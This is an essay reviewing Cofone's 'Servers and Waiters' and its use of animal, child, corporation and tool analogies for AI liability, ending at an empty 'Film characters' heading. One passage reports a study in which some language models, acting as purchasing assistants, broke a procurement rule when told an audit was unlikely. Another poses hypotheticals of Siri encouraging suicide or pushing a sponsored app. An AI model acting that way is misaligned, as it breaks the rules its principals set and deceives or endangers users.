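# Cofone's "Servers and Waiters": choosing legal analogies for AI liability

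## The question the article answers

In *Servers and Waiters*, Cofone (2018) argues that judges and legislators should compare each artificial intelligence (AI) system with a category they already have rules for, instead of sorting systems into tools and persons. The category could be a tool, a corporation, a domesticated or wild animal, a child or an adult, and its rules would be the starting point. The choice depends mainly on how far people can foresee and control what the system does.

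*Servers and Waiters: What Matters in the Law of A.I.* appeared in volume 21 of the *Stanford Technology Law Review* in spring 2018, when Ignacio Cofone was a research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute. Most of the article concerns liability, or who must pay when a system causes harm, but Cofone also discusses copyright in texts that algorithms write and asks whether a voice assistant could be an accessory to murder. The conclusion is conservative for a paper on new technology. Cofone thinks tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, may need no substantive change as long as courts apply its existing categories intelligently.

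The title comes from a complaint by a European Union commissioner, whom Cofone does not name. She told Cofone that her greatest challenge in drafting technology laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation was that most of her colleagues could not tell a server from a waiter. A server is a computer that supplies data to other computers, but in American English the word also means a waiter. The joke reflects a legal worry that lawmakers who confuse machines with people will write the wrong rules for both. Cofone cites the European Parliament as an example of lawmakers who came close to doing so.

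### The "electronic person"

Cofone says the European Parliament declared robots to be "electronic persons" and proposed to solve the liability problem simply by giving them personhood. Both claims are overstated. Cofone cites the draft of the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, prepared for the legal affairs committee in May 2016.

Delvaux argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool of its maker, owner or user. Ordinary liability rules hold a human responsible for harm that he or she could have foreseen and avoided. A robot that learns from its own experience may do things that nobody foresaw, and then those rules may leave no one liable. Delvaux therefore called for new rules under which the machine itself might bear responsibility, in part or in full. One way to do this is to make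 it a legal person, a status that companies already have and that lets them own money, owe debts and be sued. In the draft, the most sophisticated robots could become electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage they cause.

But electronic personhood is the last of six listed measures, after compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register. Delvaux asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to explore the implications of all six.

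Members had softened the wording by the time the full Parliament voted on 16 February 2017. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) still lists electronic personhood as an option, but only "in the long run", and omits the phrase about specific rights and obligations. Delvaux had called the ordinary rules insufficient for autonomous robots, but members instead asked whether they were sufficient, although another recital still states that the traditional rules fail once a robot can make autonomous decisions. Members also added that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The resolution did not have the force of law and only asked the Commission to propose legislation.

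Kalogeraki (2017), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, reported that in the debate the day before the vote, Delvaux told members that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of assimilating them to humans. But Cofone was not alone in the stronger reading. Before the vote, The Independent also used the verb "declare" in its headline, *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'*.

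The overstatement somewhat weakens Cofone's contrast with the Parliament but does little damage to the argument. In one recital of the draft, Delvaux asked whether robots are natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they need a category of their own, which is very nearly Cofone's question. Delvaux did not supply a method for answering it, and the adopted text no longer lists these options.

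Cofone's main disagreement with the draft is over how autonomy should affect liability. Under the draft, the more a robot can learn and act by itself, the less responsibility other parties should carry. The adopted text reverses this, so that greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. Cofone thinks autonomy matters for now because it makes a system harder for people to foresee and control, and so affects which people should pay. Holding the system itself liable would make sense only if it could respond to legal incentives, and in 2018 Cofone knew of no system that could.

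The European Parliament later dropped the idea of giving AI systems legal personality. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, says this is unnecessary because the harm such systems do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. A month later, Papakonstantinou and de Hert argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (2020) that the Parliament was wrong.

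### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

Suppose a delivery company uses a robot that adjusts its routes from experience. The robot tries a new shortcut and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a hip. Calo (2015) discusses a similar case involving a package-delivering robot in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*.

The pedestrian could sue the company for negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The claim is easy if the company knew that the brakes were failing and sent the robot out anyway. But a careless person is liable only for harm that someone in that position could reasonably have foreseen, a principle for which Cofone cites *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York decision of 1928. If the robot took a shortcut that nobody had ever seen it take, the company has a decent defence. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) explains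 why such defences may be common. Anyone who introduces a new technology can foresee that it will injure somebody at some point, but may not be able to foresee how or when. The possible defendants include the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer and the programmers, and each of them may have foreseen very little.

Under strict liability, the pedestrian has to prove only the damage and its cause, not carelessness. In its 2020 resolution the European Parliament gave the usual examples from national laws: cars and hazardous activities, which create a risk for the public, and animals, which their keepers cannot fully control. Delvaux had wanted strict liability as the rule for robots. The 2017 resolution left the Commission to weigh it against a "risk management" approach, which focuses on the person able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects. Balkin objects that strict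 liability may discourage people from building the machines at all. The Estonian member Kaja Kallas made the same objection in the debate that Kalogeraki reported. She opposed both strict liability and electronic personality because they shift all the responsibility onto manufacturers or robots and leave none with the people who use them.

The pedestrian might also sue the manufacturer. Product liability makes the makers and sellers of defective products pay for the harm those products cause. In many cases the victim does not have to prove negligence, but must still prove a defect. Under the EU directive of 1985, which governed such claims when the Parliament debated robots, the victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is hard to apply to a robot that worked properly when it left the factory and later learned harmful behavior, and the Parliament doubted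 that the directive was adequate for machines that learn. Calo points out a further difficulty in American law, where product liability rules apply to tangible things. A guidebook that recommends a beach with sharks does not count as a product under these rules, and robot software may or may not count as one. However, courts have allowed claims to proceed where a software fault led to physical injury.

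If a human courier, instead of the robot, carelessly runs into the pedestrian on the way to a delivery, the employer pays, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong. An employer's vicarious liability depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job.

In an example from Calo, a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and courts infer that the warehouse owner was careless, since barrels do not normally roll out of windows. If a man jumps out of the same window, courts ask whether he was acting within the scope of his employment. If a robot jumps out, it is unclear whether to treat it like the barrel or the man. Much of the outcome depends on that choice, and Cofone wants a firmer basis for making it. In Cofone's scheme, people's liability for their own acts depends on foreseeability,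 and their liability for the acts of others in their charge depends on control.

### The exchange between Calo and Balkin

The framework grows out of an exchange between two American law professors, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Jack Balkin of Yale, in the *California Law Review* and its online companion.

Calo began by arguing that a few qualities of the internet, such as how easily anyone on the network can reach anyone else, had shaped internet law. Calo expected three qualities that set robots apart to shape robotics law in the same way: embodiment, emergence and social valence.

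Embodiment is a physical presence through which a system acts on the world. It matters to American lawyers because courts early in the computer age declined to make software companies pay for purely economic losses, but did not extend that protection to physical injury. Hardly anyone would now think of suing Microsoft because Word lost a manuscript. A robot, however, has a body that can hurt people, and it runs on software that may have been written by many programmers and that nobody can test completely.

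Calo uses "emergence" to mean unpredictably useful behaviour. Cofone describes it as behaviour that is neither purely predictable nor purely random. Calo prefers the word to "autonomy" because the robots of 2015 showed nothing like intent. Engineers want emergence because a machine that finds its own way to a goal may find one that no human would have thought of. But courts assign fault using ideas such as foreseeability and control, and the builder of an emergent system has deliberately given up some of both. Calo foresees cases in which there is a victim but no perpetrator.

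Social valence is the degree to which people react to a system as if it were a living being or a person. Soldiers have put themselves in danger to save military robots. Calo reports experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, who found that people attribute mental states to robots and have trouble causing them discomfort, even though they don't believe the robots are alive. These reactions could matter in court. If someone attacks a humanlike robot and injures a bystander by mistake, Calo suggests there is an argument for treating the attacker as though they had meant to hit a person, an argument nobody would make if the attacker had aimed at a wall.

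Balkin called Calo's account "just terrific" but rejected its method. Lawyers should not look for the essential qualities of a technology, Balkin argued, because people keep changing what they do with it. Thirty years earlier, making calls away from home might have seemed essential to a mobile phone, but by 2015 people mostly used their phones for other things. Balkin also argued against treating embodiment as essential to robots, since toasters have bodies too. On this view, physical injury by robots stands out for lawyers because judges and Congress had already decided to limit liability for other kinds of digital harm. Balkin also saw little use in a sharp line between robots and software, since an algorithm can unlock a gate, sell securities or defame someone.

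Balkin replaced Calo's list with two problems. The first is how to distribute rights and duties among human beings when a machine does something nobody predicted. Many people write and alter the code, which makes it hard to find the person responsible. Balkin also expects a good deal of opportunism from owners, who will claim credit when their system invents something and plead unpredictability when it breaks someone's arm. The second problem is what Balkin calls the substitution effect. People seldom mistake a robot for a living thing, but they treat it as a substitute for one in some respects and for some purposes. A soldier mourns a bomb-disposal robot as a comrade. A government may send robots to war because robots have no families and do not come home in body bags. In both cases, Balkin thinks people who deal with the machine are really dealing with whoever deployed it.

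Cofone takes the terms embodiment, emergence and social valence from Calo, and the test of which traits are relevant from Balkin. The law governs relations between people, so a machine's trait matters only if it changes those relations. Embodiment fails this test. Cofone remarks that if Congress taxed metal, being made of metal would affect a robot's taxes but not how the law should treat robots in general. Most civil law countries also do not distinguish between economic and physical harm, the distinction that makes embodiment seem important in the United States. Emergence and social valence pass the test. Emergence corresponds to Balkin's problem of allocating responsibility, and social valence to his problem of substitution. Cofone also follows Balkin in treating robots and disembodied software together.

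Balkin had said that emergence, too, seems special only because existing law has no easy answer to injuries by self-learning systems. Cofone uses this kind of argument to set embodiment aside, yet makes emergence, which the article later splits into unpredictability and agency, the chief basis for choosing a category. There is some tension between these choices, but they are defensible, since foreseeability matters throughout negligence law and the American rule on economic loss is much more local. Still, if a legislature made every operator of an AI system strictly liable, emergence would lose much of its importance without any change in the machines.

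## How the framework places a system between tool and person

In Cofone's method, a judge starts with the legal question, such as who should pay for an injury or whether a company deceived a customer. The judge then rates the AI system on the traits that bear on that question and looks for the legal category with the most similar ratings. That category is the analog, and its rules become the baseline. The judge or legislator then adjusts those rules if they do not serve the purpose of the law in question.

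Cofone would treat a 3D printer as a tool whatever the legal question, because it has very little of any of the framework's traits. A legislature that wants to forbid people to print weapons can add that rule to the ones that already apply to tools. Most AI systems are harder to classify, and one system can have different analogs for different questions. A system is like a dog for legal purposes if it causes legal problems similar to those dogs cause. Cofone remarks that something may look, walk and bark like a dog and still not be like one in this sense.

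This spares courts from starting again with each invention. They have argued for centuries about what owners owe people bitten by their animals, and much of that argument may carry over. Cofone also borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that people who disagree about the deeper theory can often still agree that two cases are alike.

### The six analogs

Cofone first rates the six categories on embodiment, emergence and social valence. Later in the article Cofone splits emergence into agency and unpredictability, which gives this table:

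| Analog | Embodiment | Emergence (agency) | Emergence (unpredictability) | Social valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Child | Very high | High | High | Very high |
| Domesticated animal | High | Low | Low | High |
| Wild animal | High | Low | Very high | Low |
| Corporation | Very low | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Tool | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

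The unpredictability ratings are the same as the emergence ratings in the first table, so only the agency column is new. The order of the six categories from tool to person depends on the property being rated. Tools are the least unpredictable, followed by corporations and domesticated animals, then children, and finally wild animals and adults. In social valence, however, wild animals rank just above tools and corporations. A system can be close to a person in one respect and close to a tool in another, so the legal question has to come first.

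Embodiment stays in the table, but Cofone does not use it to choose an analog. Besides the arguments from Balkin, the reason is that a body creates legal problems mainly through the other traits. A realistic plastic body might fool people into thinking a robot is more human than it is, but that problem is deception, which belongs under social valence. A body may also make a robot's behaviour harder to foresee, which already counts as unpredictability. Deleting the column would change little, since each of the six categories would still have a different set of ratings.

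### Liability and deception

Cofone uses emergence for questions of liability because it concerns what the system will do, and therefore whether a programmer or owner could have foreseen the harm. Social valence concerns how other people will respond to the system. Soldiers shoot down drones without hesitation but take risks to save other robots. Cofone attributes this difference to the machines' social valence, not their abilities.

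A person who trusts a machine is easier to cheat. Cofone imagines a humanoid robot that seems to look after its owner's interests but serves someone else's commercial ones. People have ways of guarding against deception by other people, but none yet against deception by their own devices. Cofone compares the problem to the duties of professionals, whose clients have to rely on their advice. Social valence therefore matters for claims such as fraud and misrepresentation, even if the robot does exactly what its designers intended and they can fully predict its behavior.

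What people take an object to be can also matter in accident cases, because careful behaviour depends partly on it. For example, a driver can expect an oncoming car to swerve, but not a rock. Liability and deception are therefore less clearly separate than they appear in Cofone's conclusion.

### Unpredictability and agency

Cofone divides emergence into unpredictability, which is how hard it is for people to foresee the system's actions, and agency, which is whether the system itself could respond to legal incentives. This division brings back some of the idea of autonomy that Calo had avoided.

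Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, was unpredictable but had no agency. Microsoft shut it down after sixteen hours because it had begun to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust, which is a crime in Germany. Cofone thinks the law should not treat Tay's programmers as though they had typed the messages themselves, because they would have had trouble anticipating what Tay would post. But punishing Tay would have been pointless. Any responsibility had to fall on people, and how much depended on what they could have foreseen.

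In 2018, Cofone thought AI systems might continue to lack agency for a long time, but probably not forever. If a system acquired agency, it could make sense to hold the system itself liable. The liability of the people around it would depend mainly on their control over it, as it does for parents and employers. Cofone reasons that the threat of damages can influence designers only as far as they can control what they have built. This may understate designers' options, because they can still decide not to release a system they cannot control.

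Cofone also describes agency as higher-order intentionality, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), an essay from the 1990s about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dennett argues that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue already had beliefs and desires of a kind, because we can explain and predict its moves by attributing them to it. But Deep Blue showed little sign of having beliefs about its own beliefs or desires about its own desires, and Dennett considers this ability a precondition for moral responsibility. Cofone treats this test as the same as responding to legal incentives, but it is much more demanding, and the difference matters more now than it did in 2018. A system that wanted to keep its money could respond to a fine without reflecting on what it wanted.

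Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, rely on the easier test. They argue that AI agents already make decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that are not identical to those of their makers or users. If a penalty gets in the way of those goals, a competent agent will avoid the conduct that leads to it, whether or not the agent is conscious. Penalties are hard to aim, however, because what looks like one agent may be many copies that disappear when the job is done. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose that AIs run a special kind of corporation, which would have property to lose.

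There is some evidence that today's models take penalties into account, though not always in a way that increases compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions mentioned no fine, ten of the models always complied. Okamoto and colleagues then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the exact price difference. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. These two apparently treated the fine as a price for breaking the rule.

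This is weaker evidence of agency than it may seem, because the company, not the model, would have paid the fine. The models weighed the company's costs, as a human employee might, and Okamoto and colleagues did not test whether a penalty on the model itself would deter it. Still, if agency only means responding to legal incentives, it is no longer safe to assume that AI systems lack it. It is harder to say whether any of them meets Dennett's test.

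### Seeming sentient and being sentient

Cofone makes a similar division within social valence. People's reactions to a robot can help determine what protection other people need from it, but not whether the robot deserves rights of its own. A society may mistreat something, and Cofone calls it a naturalistic fallacy to infer how people should treat a robot from how they do treat it. The legal question would instead be whether the system is sentient (able to feel) or even conscious. Cofone says most people already reason like this about animals, and respect insects less than mammals because they believe insects are less sentient.

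In philosophy, a moral agent is a being that can be responsible for its actions, and a moral patient is a being whose treatment matters for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Cofone uses emergence to decide whether a system is a moral agent and social valence to decide whether it is a moral patient. A system that was both would belong at the human end of the scale, and in 2018 Cofone could find examples only in films.

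In the second table, emergence has two columns but social valence still has only one. Cofone's reason is that people tend to empathise with sentient things, and even more with conscious ones. That is a poor reason for a single scale, since Cofone made the distinction precisely because people's reactions can be wrong. A character in *2001* doubts that anyone can truthfully say whether the computer has real feelings, and the problem is now practical. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises it for "valenced" states, which feel good or bad. An AI system may have no such states but have learned from its training data to respond as though it did. Such a chatbot would have high social valence in Calo's original sense and none in the sense that matters for rights, and a single rating cannot cover both.

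### Problems with the ratings

Cofone's ratings do not always agree with the rest of the article. In the conclusion, Cofone recommends treating systems with "low emergence and low social valence" like wild animals. Wild animals have low social valence in both tables, but their emergence is very high in the first and their unpredictability is very high in the second. Perhaps Cofone meant agency, which is low for wild animals. But the next sentence of the conclusion also gives corporations low emergence, and their agency is very low. Whether one substitutes agency or unpredictability for emergence, only five of the six categories match the table.

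This is probably a slip, but it could mislead a reader who relies on the conclusion. Earlier in the article, Cofone gives self-driving cars these same ratings, low emergence and low social valence, and compares them with domesticated animals.

Corporations are a bigger problem because they have the same low unpredictability as domesticated animals. The two differ in social valence, but that does not help choose between them in an ordinary injury case, where Cofone relies on emergence. This leaves agency, which is low for domesticated animals and very low for corporations. Cofone thought AI systems had no agency, so a fairly predictable system ought to match the corporation. Yet Cofone prefers the domesticated animal for such systems. The choice affects who pays for an injury. The victim of a dog bite sues the owner, but a corporation that injures someone pays out of its own funds, and its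 shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

Cofone's agency rating for corporations is hard to defend. It puts them level with tools and below dogs, although corporations pay fines and change their conduct to avoid them, which is what Cofone means by agency. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that work like beliefs and goals and can act on them. List argues that firms can meet this standard, and that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. List thinks that, under certain conditions, corporations can also have moral agency, which is more demanding.

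Cofone might answer that a corporation acts only through its officers. But the officers are adults with very high agency, so it would be odd to rate the corporation's agency as low as a hammer's. If the corporation were rated high instead, it would be a natural analog for AI systems that respond to penalties, which is close to what Arbel and colleagues propose.

The wild animal has a different weakness as an analog. Its keeper is strictly liable because the animal belongs to a dangerous kind, not because it is unpredictable. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), a standard jury instruction, makes keepers responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a class handout, reproduces the definition of a wild animal in the Restatement (Third) of Torts,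 an influential summary of American law. The animal must belong to a kind that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

The owner of a tiger cannot tell when it will attack but can easily foresee that it might. Cofone's unpredictability column thus combines two different things, unpredictable behaviour and unforeseeable harm. A program that produces surprising but harmless text could get the same rating as the tiger, although the reason for the tiger rule does not apply to it. The Restatement's rule for other animals fits Cofone's interest in foreseeability better. Their owners are strictly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind, and the harm resulted from those tendencies.

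The ratings are also rough. Cofone explains in a footnote that they are averages, so a wild animal can sometimes be highly predictable and a child highly unpredictable. Cofone adds that people find their neighbours easier to predict, on average, than the squirrels in the park. Yet adults and wild animals both have the top rating for unpredictability. A four-level scale may be too coarse to show the difference.

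Cofone does not provide a procedure for rating a new system either. It is unclear, for instance, whether a judge should take the point of view of the programmer, who has seen the test results, or that of the owner, who has not. A delivery robot that goes wrong once in a million trips might count as predictable because it so rarely fails, or as unpredictable because nobody can tell when it will. Two judges could reasonably disagree and choose different analogs. Cofone also provides no column for control, despite considering it central to vicarious liability. Two equally unpredictable machines may differ greatly in control if only one has an off switch.

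Cofone's reply to some of these objections is that an analogy does not imply that the system resembles its analog in every way, and a judge needs only the trait relevant to the legal question. So it does little harm that adults and wild animals have the same rating for unpredictability. Someone deciding whether to hold the system itself liable would look at agency, on which the two differ greatly. And because the analog provides only a baseline, a court can depart from any rule that makes no sense for software.

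This helps less when the judge has already picked the relevant trait and the ratings still point to the wrong analog, as they do with corporations and domesticated animals. Baselines also matter somewhat in themselves, because anyone who wants to depart from one has to justify doing so. If a court starts from strict liability for wild animals, the owner of an erratic but harmless program has to explain why the rule should not apply.

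## What the framework says about particular cases

Cofone's main worked example is a self-driving car that drives off a cliff when its system fails. The passenger is severely injured and sues the manufacturer. Cofone cites a similar real accident, in which a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a highway divider, killing its driver.

### The car and the dog

Because the car has low emergence and low social valence, Cofone compares it to a domesticated animal such as a dog and would hold the manufacturer strictly liable for the crash. The passenger owns the car, but the manufacturer owns the driving program and only licenses it to the passenger. The manufacturer is therefore like the dog's owner when the program fails, but it would not be liable on this basis for failures in the rest of the car.

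Cofone also gives an economic reason. A dog's owner is the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The neighbour can take a few precautions, but the owner can prevent a bite more easily. When a car drives itself, the manufacturer's programmers have the most control over it and can predict its failures most easily. If the company has to pay for crashes, it has a reason to prevent them. A legislature could still change the baseline, for example by using a tax to subsidise accident insurance while the industry is young.

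If the analog were a child, the company would take the parent's place, and the passenger would have to show that the company had supervised the software negligently. Cofone rejects this because the software has no agency, so its programmers determine its behaviour more directly than parents determine a child's. The law should also encourage programmers to take care when they design the system, rather than supervise it afterwards. But care after the sale matters too, because a manufacturer that collects data from its cars and sends them software updates can prevent some crashes that nobody foresaw at the design stage. Strict liability gives the manufacturer a reason to take care both during design and after the sale.

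Treating the car as a tool would lead to an ordinary product liability claim. Cofone explains in a footnote that manufacturers in many common law jurisdictions are liable only if they were at fault, whereas the animal comparison shifts the burden of proof onto them. A self-driving car is also less predictable than most products. The point about fault matters less in the United States, where victims often have to prove only a defect. A strict liability rule like the one for dogs would remove even that requirement, but by making fault irrelevant rather than by shifting the burden of proof.

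### Which dog law?

The result depends on which dog-bite rule a court borrows. In the main text, Cofone writes that an owner is strictly liable for a bite even if the dog had never bitten before and nobody expected it to. A footnote gives the narrower common law rule, under which strict liability typically begins only after "one free bite" has shown that the dog is dangerous. Statutes in many American states drop this condition. Cofone cites *Collier v. Zambito* (New York) for the common law rule and *Pingaro v. Rossi* (New Jersey) for the statutory one.

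If the car is compared to a dog, the manufacturer would pay for its unexpected plunge off the cliff under a statute like New Jersey's. Under New York's common law in 2018, the passenger might have recovered nothing, because an owner was strictly liable only if they knew or should have known of the danger. The state's highest court had also ruled out negligence claims against the owners of domestic animals in *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006).

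The New York Court of Appeals changed the state's rule in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025). Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was delivering a package when a 70-pound dog slipped past its owner and bit her shoulder. The owner testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. But two other postal workers swore that it used to snarl and slam itself against the window when they came, so loudly that anyone at home would have noticed. The court held that this was enough for a trial on strict liability, even without proof of an earlier bite. It also overruled *Bard* on negligence, so Flanders could sue for negligence too. About 36 states already recognised such negligence claims in 2015.

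A near miss or a failed test might serve as a warning about a self-driving car, as snarling at the window does for a dog. A manufacturer that records how its cars behave will often have had such a warning, and a court that borrowed New York's rule could then hold it strictly liable for the first serious crash. If the car failed without warning, the passenger would have to prove negligence.

It is also unclear what counts as one dog when thousands of cars may run the same program. If each car is a separate dog, a crash in one may reveal little about the others. If the program is the dog, as Cofone's point about ownership suggests, one crash puts the manufacturer on notice for the whole fleet.

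*Flanders* also makes the dog and child analogs more alike. In that 2025 decision, the New York Court of Appeals allowed negligence claims against animal owners. It quoted Judge R.S. Smith's dissent in *Bard*, in which he asked why someone who is negligent in managing a car or a child should be liable, but not someone who is negligent in managing a horse or a bull. In New York, the choice between the two analogs would therefore matter much less when a system fails without warning.

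### Whether the dog does any work

Other writers had already compared robots with animals, but they drew different rules from the comparison. Schaerer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. The legal philosopher John Danaher quotes their proposal in his blog post *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019).

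Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, compared self-driving cars with dogs because both are property and both can act independently. According to the abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen reprinted in *Liability for self-driving car crashes*, they wanted the cars' owners to be strictly liable. They thought this would be fair and would not slow the technology's spread.

Analogies to the same kind of animal have led to negligence liability for the owner, strict liability for the owner and, in Cofone's article, strict liability for the manufacturer. Cofone's conclusion rests mostly on the cost argument, which would point to the manufacturer even without the dog analogy. The analogy alone would more naturally point to the car's owner, who in this example is the injured passenger.

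Cofone's other argument for holding the manufacturer liable is that it owns the software. Ownership is a weak basis for accident law because companies write their own licences. If the manufacturer sold the program outright, the passenger would become the dog's owner under the analogy and have nobody to sue, even though the programmers would be just as able to prevent the crash.

The cost argument has limits too. A car owner who ignores a warning light or refuses a software update may be the person who could have prevented a crash most cheaply. The argument also doesn't always require strict liability, because a negligence rule gives manufacturers a reason to be careful as long as courts can tell careful programming from careless, and strict liability has the advantage when they can't.

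Keating, in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, gives a different reason for strict liability, that autonomous vehicles lack the basic powers of moral agency. Keating also notes that federal regulators decided almost ten years earlier that a vehicle's operating system can count as its driver. For that purpose, the closest analogy is to a human being rather than a dog.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, whose objections Danaher discusses on Philosophical Disquisitions, reject the animal comparison. They argue that an animal's owner trains something nature supplied, while people create a robot entirely. They would apply strict liability or negligence to robots simply because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability. Danaher replies that people have bred domestic animals for generations, and that robots are built by large teams who rely on existing components and may not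 understand their own software.

Danaher thinks a more useful difference is how much control the law can require. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The law does not require dog owners to install anything similar, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. As long as cars cannot suffer, a legislature can require carmakers to install an emergency shutdown without this worry, and the dog analogy is helpful here mainly because it shows this difference. Cofone mentions a shutdown as something regulators might add to the baseline.

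### Tay

Cofone is lenient towards the programmers of Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, because Tay's messages were hard to foresee. *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (2019), The Regulatory Review's summary of the article, presents this as a preference for a foreseeability test over strict liability.

That is hard to reconcile with the car example, in which the manufacturer of a fairly predictable car is liable even for a failure that nobody expected. Microsoft may escape liability because its chatbot was so unpredictable. Cofone later groups Tay with systems that resemble wild animals, whose keepers are strictly liable. Under that analogy, if Tay had caused an injury, Microsoft would have been liable even if it could not have foreseen the injury.

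The results are compatible if Cofone's leniency towards Tay's programmers applies only to crimes. It is reasonable to demand more before convicting a programmer of Holocaust denial than before making a company pay damages. Cofone distinguishes criminal from civil liability for Siri, but not clearly for Tay.

Whether Tay's behaviour was foreseeable also depends on how one describes it. Microsoft could hardly have predicted the individual messages. But according to a headline Cofone cites, Twitter users taught Tay racism, and a company that lets strangers on the internet teach its chatbot can expect some of them to abuse the opportunity. A court that described the behaviour this way could find Microsoft negligent without comparing Tay to an animal.

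### Mathgen and the monkey's photograph

Mathgen is a program that generates mathematics papers at random. Cofone rates it high in unpredictability and low in social valence, and so compares it to a wild animal. The legal question is who, if anyone, should own the copyright in its papers.

A word processor is a tool, so the person who types is the author. Comparing Mathgen with a wild animal doesn't settle who wrote its papers, so Cofone turns to the purpose of copyright. If the aim is to produce more works, the law could give the copyright to someone who would respond to the incentive, such as the programmer. If the aim is to get more people to create, the papers should stay in the public domain, because no human went through the creative process of writing them.

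Mathgen is an odd example of emergence, because it is rated highly for being random, and Cofone's definition excludes purely random behaviour. The same reasoning would apply the wild-animal analogy to a pair of dice. A program that had learned to write from examples would have been a better example.

Cofone looks to *Naruto v. Slater* for guidance on works by wild animals. A monkey grabbed the photographer David Slater's camera and took a picture of itself, which Slater published. The animal rights organisation PETA sued on the monkey's behalf, claiming that the monkey was the author. The district court held that only humans can obtain copyright under the statute, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 2018.

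Cofone then writes that the Ninth Circuit gave the copyright to Slater, but in the article's own footnote on the appeal, Cofone reports only that copyright is limited to humans. Cofone does write that the photographer should keep the rights, but in a footnote describing the district court's decision. Rejecting the monkey's claim does not by itself make Slater the author. The picture may have no author, in which case anyone can use it.

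Cofone suggests that a copyright for Slater could encourage photographers to spend money on getting animals to take pictures, and that a copyright for Mathgen's programmer could work the same way. Anyone who accepts this argument for Slater should accept it for the programmer too, while anyone who finds the incentive too indirect should leave both works in the public domain. This is a reasonable argument for treating the two alike, but unless a court has ruled for Slater, *Naruto* gives no reason to prefer copyright to the public domain.

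### Siri and the hidden body

Cofone's example from criminal law is a murderer who asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, how to hide a body. In Cofone's account, Siri gave helpful advice and the man concealed the crime for a while. Cofone cites two news reports from August 2014. According to one headline, a court heard that the accused man had asked Siri where to hide the body. The other mentions only a photo on his phone of such a query, which does not prove who asked it. Neither headline says that Siri's answer helped. It is safer to treat the case as a hypothetical.

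Apple's programmers can predict most of what Siri will say, so Cofone again compares it to a domesticated animal. In most places, pet owners are not criminally liable for what their pets do unless local law has declared the animal dangerous. In New York, the owner must also have been negligent and the bite must have caused a serious injury. By analogy, neither Apple nor its employees would be guilty of a crime unless the company had intended Siri to help cover up a murder.

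Cofone sees no point in prosecuting Siri itself, because Siri cannot tell right from wrong and a machine that did not evolve by natural selection may not care about money, time or its own survival. The second reason is weaker for AI agents that pursue goals, because an agent cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off.

In tort, however, Cofone would hold Apple strictly liable, to encourage careful design. This is harder to accept than the result for the car. The murder victim was already dead when the man asked Siri the question, and Cofone does not explain who would sue or for what harm. Dog law is also a poor guide, because a dog injures people directly, while Siri would only have given information to a man who then chose to act on it.

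Cofone acknowledges in a footnote that Siri may only have given the man information he could easily have found online, and that Google would not be criminally liable for leading him to it. To avoid this difficulty, Cofone imagines a user who asks Siri about suicide and receives encouragement. A claim for damages makes more sense in this case because the harm follows the advice. But under the common law rule for dogs, Apple would be strictly liable only if it knew or should have known that Siri was prone to give such answers.

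Cofone also uses Siri to show that the right analog may depend on the legal question. Suppose Siri pretends to care only about a user, remarks that he has been inactive lately and recommends a sponsored fitness app. The issue is now deception, so social valence matters more than emergence. Yet Cofone again chooses a domesticated animal, this time a trained monkey that does what its programmers say, so the analog stays the same even though the question has changed. The choice is also odd because Cofone rates Siri low on social valence and domesticated animals high.

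### Film characters

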